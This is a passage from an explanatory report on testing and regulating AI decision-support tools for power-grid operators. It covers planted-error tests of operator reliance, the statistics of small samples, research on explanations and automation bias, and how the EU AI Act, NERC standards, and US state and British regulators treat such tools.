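Recording operators' judgements before they see the tool's advice helps show whether the advice led to a mistake. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of software that detects attacks on drones, logs people's decisions before and after they use the AI interface. It measures how often people switch to correct advice after a wrong first judgement, and how often they keep a correct first judgement when the advice is wrong. In the invented example with 40 planted errors, operators might be right at first in 32 cases and keep their answer in 24 of them, or 75 per cent. In the other eight, they would have abandoned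 a correct decision after seeing the tool's wrong advice. Asking for a first judgement may make people more careful, so testers should leave it out of some sessions.

The log of opened displays can explain the remaining mistakes. Fallon (2026), in *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC*, a presentation on training in PNNL's simulated control room, proposes comparing the displays an operator opens after an event with an ideal sequence:

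content accuracy = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

order accuracy = L / K

where TP is the number of steps in both sequences, FP the number of extra steps and FN the number of missing ones. K is the number of steps in common, and L is the length of the longest run of them in the right order, ignoring any steps in between. An operator who opens four of the five ideal displays and one unnecessary one scores 4/6, or 67 per cent, for content. If three of those four are in the right order, the order score is 75 per cent.

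When a test deliberately gives operators wrong advice, the most useful thing to log is whether they opened the display that contradicted it. If they didn't, the screen layout or the time limit may be the cause, but if they opened it and still accepted the advice, they may need training. Comparing their steps with an ideal sequence is less reliable, because two good operators can reach the same conclusion through different steps.

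Some of the tools for these tests already exist. According to CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, the AI4REALNET project has defined 62 performance measures and 12 scenarios, along with software agents that simulate failures and cyberattacks to test the AI. Testers could probably adapt these agents to corrupt the advice an operator sees.

### What a handful of operators can establish

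If eight operators each face one planted error and all catch it, the true miss rate could still be as high as 31 per cent (with 95 per cent confidence, since 0.69⁸ is about 0.05). If two of the eight miss it, the observed miss rate is 25 per cent, but the true rate could be from about 3 to 65 per cent.

By the formula used earlier for fault tools, a company needs 59 planted errors without a single miss to support a miss rate of 5 per cent, and 149 to support 1 in 50. These cases have to be independent, and several answers from one person are not, because a careful operator tends to be careful every time. If each of eight operators faces eight errors, statisticians divide the 64 cases by

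1 + (k − 1)ρ

where k is the number of cases per person and ρ measures how alike one person's results are. With ρ at 0.2, the 64 cases are worth only about 27. Even a perfect record would then leave a miss rate of up to about 11 per cent possible.

TenneT's eight operators were the tool's only users, so their trust score describes everyone using it at the time. But a safety case depends on the decisions that they and their successors will make, possibly in situations the test did not cover. ACAT had a single participant, so its results cannot show how operators differ.

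When a test finds misses, the safety case should use the upper confidence limit instead of the observed rate. If operators miss 16 of 40 independent planted errors, the observed miss rate is 40 per cent but the upper limit is about 54 per cent. If 2 per cent of the tool's advice is wrong, the company should then plan for 1.1 per cent of decisions to be bad, instead of 0.8 per cent. Until the company has run such a test, the cautious assumption is that operators catch no wrong advice, so the tool and its automatic checks must be safe enough on their own.

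Operators are hard to recruit for these tests because they work shifts and control rooms can't spare them for long. To encourage utilities to take part, PNNL offers training hours that count towards NERC certification. Several companies that use the same tool could also put the same planted errors into their regular simulator training and combine the results.

### One plan or several

GridOptions shows several plans so that operators can compare them, but the 2025 evaluation did not test it against a version that shows a single plan.

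Showing the operator several plans also protects against only some errors. The operator can choose a better plan if the tool ranks them badly. But if the forecast is wrong or the network model shows a breaker in the wrong position, every plan in the table contains the same error, and their agreement may make the wrong advice more convincing.

Koster and colleagues listened to TenneT's operators think aloud as they worked, and concluded that a tool should offer one plan in real time, a set of plans a few hours ahead, and separate sets for different weather forecasts a day ahead. In their real-time design, which is still a proposal, the operator first limits the search, for instance to one region, and so keeps some of the judgement. Operators have the least time to check a plan in real time, so the single-plan version most needs a planted-error test.

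Another option is for the tool to show where the problem is and leave the remedy to the operator. Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do* describes an experiment with about 300 chess players that compared a signal to pay attention with a recommended action. The researchers chose chess because its AI advice is extremely accurate, so the experiment examines the drawbacks of relying on good advice and can't show which signal helps people catch bad advice. A tool that only warns can't recommend the wrong remedy, but it gives up most of the benefit of a switching tool.

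### Confidence, explanations and judgement first

A confidence score helps operators focus on doubtful advice if wrong answers tend to score low. PNNL (2023) reports that a few hours of human work evaluating a grid program's decisions greatly improved the program's ability to assess them and, in some analyses, doubled the accuracy of its confidence score. This finding does not cover how operators use the score.

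A confidence score can also make operators less careful with high-confidence recommendations. Suppose 20 recommendations in 1,000 are wrong, 12 of those have low confidence, and operators catch 90 per cent of the 12. If they catch 40 per cent of the other eight, they miss 6 of the 20 in total. If high confidence reassures them and they catch only one of the eight, they miss about 8, or 40 per cent, the same miss rate as in the example at the start. Errors from an out-of-date network map are likely to have high confidence, because nothing in the model's input shows that the map is wrong.

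Explanations, though popular, can make people less likely to catch wrong advice. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues had people judge the tone of product reviews and answer law-school admission questions with AI help. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Also in 2021, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Those who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

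These experiments used members of the public, and control engineers may behave differently because they know far more about the subject. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, warns that studies with lay users and crowd-workers (people paid small sums for online tasks) limit what anyone can conclude about real users, and that results from one task are hard to apply to another because evaluations aren't uniform. The experiments are still reason enough to test an explanation before relying on it as a safeguard.

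The most useful explanation is probably one that an operator can check against another source. If the explanation reads "This plan assumes that breaker 14 is closed, last confirmed at 09:12", the operator can verify the breaker's position. A chart of the inputs that most influenced the neural network does not give the operator a specific claim to check, and it may look reasonable even if the inputs are wrong.

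The best evidence suggests that people catch more wrong advice when they have to think before accepting it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in 2021 with 199 people whose task was to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. As a group, these designs led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions than ordinary explanations did, although they still accepted some.

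In a milder version, tested in *Engaging with AI* (2025), participants stated how confident they were and how confident they thought the AI was. Their trust in the AI fell slightly, though we can't tell from ratings alone whether that fall was justified. Ratings of satisfaction and reliability did not change significantly.

Asking for the operator's judgement first takes time that may not be available during a fast-moving fault, so it suits day-ahead planning much better. An operator could mark the hours and lines that look worrying before GridOptions displays its plans, and the software could highlight any disagreement. A company could also require this for only a random tenth of cases, which would keep operators in practice and continuously record how often they change a correct judgement after seeing the plans.

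In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people gave the poorest ratings to the designs that did most to stop them from accepting wrong suggestions. Operators may react the same way, so a company that chooses its display by usability score could end up with the one that leads operators to accept the most wrong advice.

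## What regulators require and who approves a tool

Network companies mostly decide whether a machine-learning tool is ready for the control room. Regulators in the European Union, the United States and Britain impose duties on the companies that build or use such tools, and check some of the evidence after the tools go live. They don't routinely test the tools beforehand, and none appears to set a maximum rate of wrong advice or a minimum share of errors that operators must catch.

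### When the EU's AI Act applies

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include safety components in the management and operation of electricity supply. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current text, shows that the Act covers any provider that sells an AI system in the EU, wherever the provider is based.

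Eurelectric complained that network companies lacked guidance on what counts as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) partly fills that gap. Under the draft, a safety component must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure against risks that could injure people or damage property. It can do this by detecting a dangerous situation or an urgent need for maintenance, preventing, limiting or mitigating harm, or supervising another safety system. A system that only informs, organises or optimises does not qualify as a safety component.

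The user must also be a "critical entity", a company that a member state has formally identified as essential under a separate directive. The same tool could therefore be high-risk at a national transmission operator and unregulated at a small municipal network. A vendor may not know which customers are critical entities, because customers don't have to disclose it. They can instead use the contract to require that the tool comply with the high-risk rules.

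### A forecast, a fault locator and a switching recommender

In its online list of examples, the European Commission classifies demand forecasting as outside the high-risk category because other systems handle the core safety functions. It also excludes a system that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes. The Commission accepts that a wrong forecast could mislead the market and affect grid stability, but sees no direct link between the system and that harm.

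The feeder tool from the earlier sections is harder to classify. Its purpose is to restore power faster, which is not a safety function in the Commission's sense, and protection relays and a separate check back it up. Under the draft, companies should take such backups into account. The high-risk category is also meant for failures that endanger people on a large scale. A wrong fault location could lead to someone being electrocuted, but it would usually endanger only one crew or a few passers-by. The tool is therefore probably not high-risk under the draft.

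The answer changes if a vendor sells a learned model as a detector of fallen conductors or uses one to block unsafe re-energisation, because both are protective functions. The Act could then regulate the safeguard more strictly than the tool whose mistakes it guards against. A final check written as ordinary rules, with no AI, would fall outside the Act, which is one more reason to build it that way.

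A court might classify the feeder tool differently. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) explains that the Act treats a component as a safety component if it is intended to perform a safety function or if its failure would be dangerous. The Commission applies the second test to household gas appliances. Software that optimises their combustion is a safety component, whatever its stated purpose, because a failure could cause an explosion or carbon monoxide poisoning. For critical infrastructure, the draft applies only the first test. It is hard to see why software that might energise a fallen conductor should face a less strict test than software that might produce carbon monoxide.

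The classification of a switching recommender depends on why the company uses it. Searching for cheaper network layouts is optimisation, so it falls outside the high-risk category. Relieving overloads is closer to protection, and the Commission's examples conflict on this use. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists as high-risk a system that detects anomalies in grid data to monitor critical functions such as load distribution and grid stability. But the Commission also lists two similar systems that it considers to have no direct safety function. One detects anomalies for an operator to check, and the other warns of impending outages so that staff can switch loads in time. A vendor could describe the same product in any of these ways.

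The examples also fit badly with the Commission's position on human involvement. Under the draft, a person's approval does not affect whether a use is on the Annex III list, so a vendor cannot escape the category by adding an approval step. Yet the Commission excludes the outage-warning system partly because it "does not act on itself" and only adds to the operator's options.

A closed-loop controller that disconnects load to stop a cascade would almost certainly be classed as high-risk when used at a critical entity. Its vendor could not avoid that classification by splitting the controller into a forecasting module and a switching module, because the Commission assesses linked modules, including AI agents that work together, as one system.

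All of this could still change. The consultation ran until 23 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), and no final version seems to have followed. Even a final version would not be legally binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledges.

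### The duties and who assesses them

Most duties fall on the provider, usually the company that develops the tool. The Act states them in general terms:

| Duty | What the provider must do | What the Act leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify foreseeable risks, reduce them, and test against measures and thresholds chosen in advance | The thresholds |
| Accuracy | Reach an appropriate level and state it in the instructions | What level is appropriate for a given tool |
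| Logging | Build in automatic records of events and keep those it controls for at least six months | Whether the records are complete enough to reproduce a decision |
| Human oversight | Enable people to understand the tool's limits, override it and stop it | How often people must catch its mistakes |

The fault tool identifies the right section for 96.6 per cent of all faults but only 70 per cent of those with a fallen conductor. If it were high-risk under the Act, its provider would have to disclose known dangers as well as average accuracy. But the weakness becomes known only if someone tests fallen-conductor faults separately, and the Act has no electricity-specific rule that requires such a test. Six months of logs may also be too short to capture a dangerous mistake that a tool makes once every two years.

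The article on human oversight mentions automation bias, which is unusual in a law. It requires providers to enable the people overseeing a tool to remain aware of this bias. A paragraph in the manual might satisfy this requirement, but planted-error tests suggest that awareness alone won't make people catch wrong advice.

The network company that uses the tool, which the Act calls the deployer, has lighter duties, such as assigning competent people to oversee it. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own brand on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or sets up a general-purpose language model for a high-risk purpose. A transmission operator that develops its own tools is a provider from the start.

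Before a high-risk system goes live, someone must assess whether it conforms to the Act. According to Data Protection Report, this can be the provider or a notified body, which is an independent organisation authorised to do the work. For critical infrastructure, Article 43 of the Act prescribes the provider's own assessment, so no outsider has to examine the model before the provider declares conformity, affixes the CE mark and registers the system.

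National authorities can demand the documentation later and can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. A provider must report within two days any incident in which its system seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but a change that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment does not count as substantial. A provider that included yearly retraining in that assessment could therefore avoid a new one each time. The network company should still repeat its own tests after each retraining.

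### The delay to December 2027

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for Annex III systems. According to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

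Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. Once the EU has published a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding duty. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked for these standards in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. A quality-management standard covers how a company organises its work, so it will not specify how many examples of fallen conductors a vendor's test set needs.

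The delay also affects tools already in use. McCann FitzGerald notes that a system in use before 2 December 2027 stays outside the high-risk rules unless its design changes significantly. Systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A network company that put a tool into service in November 2027 could therefore have a reason not to improve it, because a significant design change would make the rules apply. It is unclear whether retraining alone counts as such a change.

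### North American reliability standards

In the United States, NERC writes reliability standards and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) makes them binding. NERC's *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, filed with the Department of Energy in April 2024, describe more than 100 standards that apply to over 1,800 registered companies. NERC and six regional bodies review all or a sample of the companies' records. The standards cover the high-voltage system and exclude local distribution, so they would not apply to the feeder tool.

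Transmission standards mostly regulate the result and leave the choice of software to the company. TOP-001 requires operators to assess the state of the network at least every 30 minutes and to act when it exceeds its operating limits. Breaching a limit still counts as a breach if the operator was following a neural network's advice.

TOP-010 comes closer to regulating the tool. It requires operators to have a procedure for judging the quality of the data and analysis behind those assessments. They must also have a monitor that warns them if the alarm processor fails, as it did unnoticed at FirstEnergy in 2003. If a learned model supplied part of the assessment, the company would have to set its own criteria for the quality of the model's output.

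NERC's cyber-security standards, known as CIP, apply to equipment whose loss or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. A real-time switching tool may well meet that test, but a tool that plans the next day's switching probably does not. Depending on how important the system is, the company must control access to it, record its software configuration, manage changes and assess its suppliers. These duties help protect a model from attackers, but none of them concerns the accuracy of its answers.

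As of 2025, none of the standards required a company to validate a trained model. The closest is MOD-033, which requires planners to compare their simulation model of the grid with the grid's real behaviour at least every two years. This helps anyone who trains or checks a learned tool on that simulation model, but it does not test the tool itself. CIP-015, which FERC approved in June 2025, requires companies to monitor traffic inside their control networks. This monitoring could reveal an intruder tampering with a trained model, but not that the model has become inaccurate because the grid changed.

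NERC's 2024 comments were mostly about the benefits of AI. NERC suggested, for example, that AI could adjust protection settings automatically and let less experienced operators do the work of senior ones. It called its list of uses preliminary and disclosed that some of the material it had reviewed was AI-generated. The idea about less experienced operators deserves caution, because in the mammogram experiment the least experienced radiologists were the most easily misled by wrong suggestions.

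### New York and Connecticut

State regulators supervise the distribution companies that NERC's standards don't cover. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to report on their use of AI. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that within 60 days (by about 16 November), each utility must file an inventory of every use of AI in its operations and disclose its policies and procedures, which the regulator will compare with commonly accepted AI governance frameworks. According to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, utilities will then file reports twice a year, which will help the regulator decide what further rules it needs.

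The first reports are not due yet, and none seems to have appeared. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI for customer service, inspections and mapping, and to identify equipment problems before they affect customers. National Grid told WXXI News that it would provide the inventory.

The order defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. Read literally, that includes a conventional optimiser and perhaps even a straight line fitted to past demand. A broad definition does little harm in an inventory, since it mainly makes the list longer, and it prevents utilities from leaving out a tool by calling it statistics. The bigger gap is that the order, as reported, covers what the tools are and how utilities govern them, but not how often they are wrong. A utility could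 fully describe its fault locator and approval procedure without giving any error rates.

Connecticut may follow. On 13 October 2026 the state's attorney general, William Tong, and its consumer counsel, Claire Coleman, petitioned the utility regulator, PURA, to open a similar review. Greenwich Free Press' *AG Tong and Consumer Counsel Coleman Petition PURA for Probe* lists the proposed subjects, which include storm response, grid operations and outside vendors. Utilities would have to report each system's objectives and the level of human oversight. Keller (2026), in *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use*, notes that the petition cites statements by the utilities Avangrid and Eversource about adopting AI tools. (WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* describes the review as covering the regulator's own use of AI, which is a mistake.)

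One argument for the petition is that recent wildfires in California were ten times bigger than a utility's AI had forecast. This is weak evidence about AI, because a conventional forecast of the same fires might have been just as wrong. The stronger argument is that nobody outside the companies knows which tools they use. Coleman accepts that AI could lower customers' costs. Rory Christian, chairman of New York's commission, says it may bring New Yorkers net benefits in some cases, and neither state has proposed a ban.

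### Britain and the joint cyber-security guidance

In May 2025, Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, published guidance on the ethical use of AI. It covers governance, risk management and staff competence, and aims to make AI safe, secure, fair and environmentally sustainable. The guidance is voluntary and adds no new duties.

The binding rules are older and apply whatever technology a company uses. Network companies hold licences from Ofgem, which can fine them up to 10 per cent of turnover for a breach. Safety law also requires them to reduce risks to workers and the public as far as is reasonably practicable. If the feeder tool's advice led to an electrocution, investigators would ask what the company had done to prevent it, and the safety case would be its main defence. But the company does not need a regulator to accept the safety case before it uses the tool, whereas ONR can refuse permission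 for important changes at a nuclear site.

In December 2025, cyber-security agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain and several other countries issued joint principles for AI in operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. The agencies advise companies to learn how AI can fail, use it only where the benefits justify the added risk, govern and test it, and keep human oversight and a safe fallback. They also warn against letting language models make safety decisions.

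The agencies' most practical advice is to send data out of the control network to the AI tool, instead of giving the tool a permanent connection into the network. This suits an advisory tool such as a day-ahead planner, whose output a person reads on a separate screen. A closed-loop controller needs a path back to the breakers, so the company has to protect that path by other means, such as a safety filter inside the control network.

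### The requirements compared

| Source of the requirement | Binding? | Evidence required | Who checks it | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk tools only | Yes, from 2 December 2027 | Risk management, tests, technical documents, logs | The provider beforehand; national authorities afterwards | Fines; withdrawal from the market |
| NERC standards, high-voltage network only | Yes | Records of compliance with operating and security duties | NERC and its regional bodies | Fines that can exceed $1 million per violation per day |
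| New York order | Yes | Inventory of AI uses; policies and procedures | Public Service Commission | Possibly new rules |
| Connecticut petition | Not yet | Objectives, oversight and policies for each system | PURA, if it opens a review | None yet |
| Ofgem guidance | No | None prescribed | The company | None directly; licence and safety duties still apply |
| Joint cyber-security guidance | No | None prescribed | The company | None directly |

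### Specific rules or existing duties

Existing duties cover most of the harm that a learned tool can do. A transmission operator has to keep the network within its limits and a distributor has to protect its workers, whatever software they use. These duties apply without a definition of AI, and a vendor cannot avoid them by describing a product differently. Rules specific to AI can also keep useful tools out of control rooms. If a fault locator would shorten thousands of outages and paperwork delays it for two years, customers go without power for longer in the meantime, and incident reports will not record that harm.

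But duties about results work only when bad results are frequent enough to notice. The target for the feeder tool was one injury in 1,000 years. A tool ten times worse would cause one in 100 years, and a regulator that waited for accidents could not tell the two apart. For risks this rare, a regulator has to examine test evidence before anything goes wrong, and few current requirements oblige companies to produce the right kind.

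The AI Act requires tests, but the Commission's draft probably excludes most advisory tools, the kind control rooms are adopting first. The draft's narrow reading of the Act is reasonable for load forecasts but much less convincing for a tool that shows an engineer which section is safe to energise.

Regulators may do better to add a few precise demands to existing duties than to rely on a general law on AI. They could require, for example, separate error rates for the most dangerous cases, new tests after each retraining, and measurements of how often operators miss wrong advice. The same demands make sense for a conventional optimiser, so the definition of AI would hardly matter. New York's regulator could start by asking for these figures in the second round of reports, due in spring 2027.
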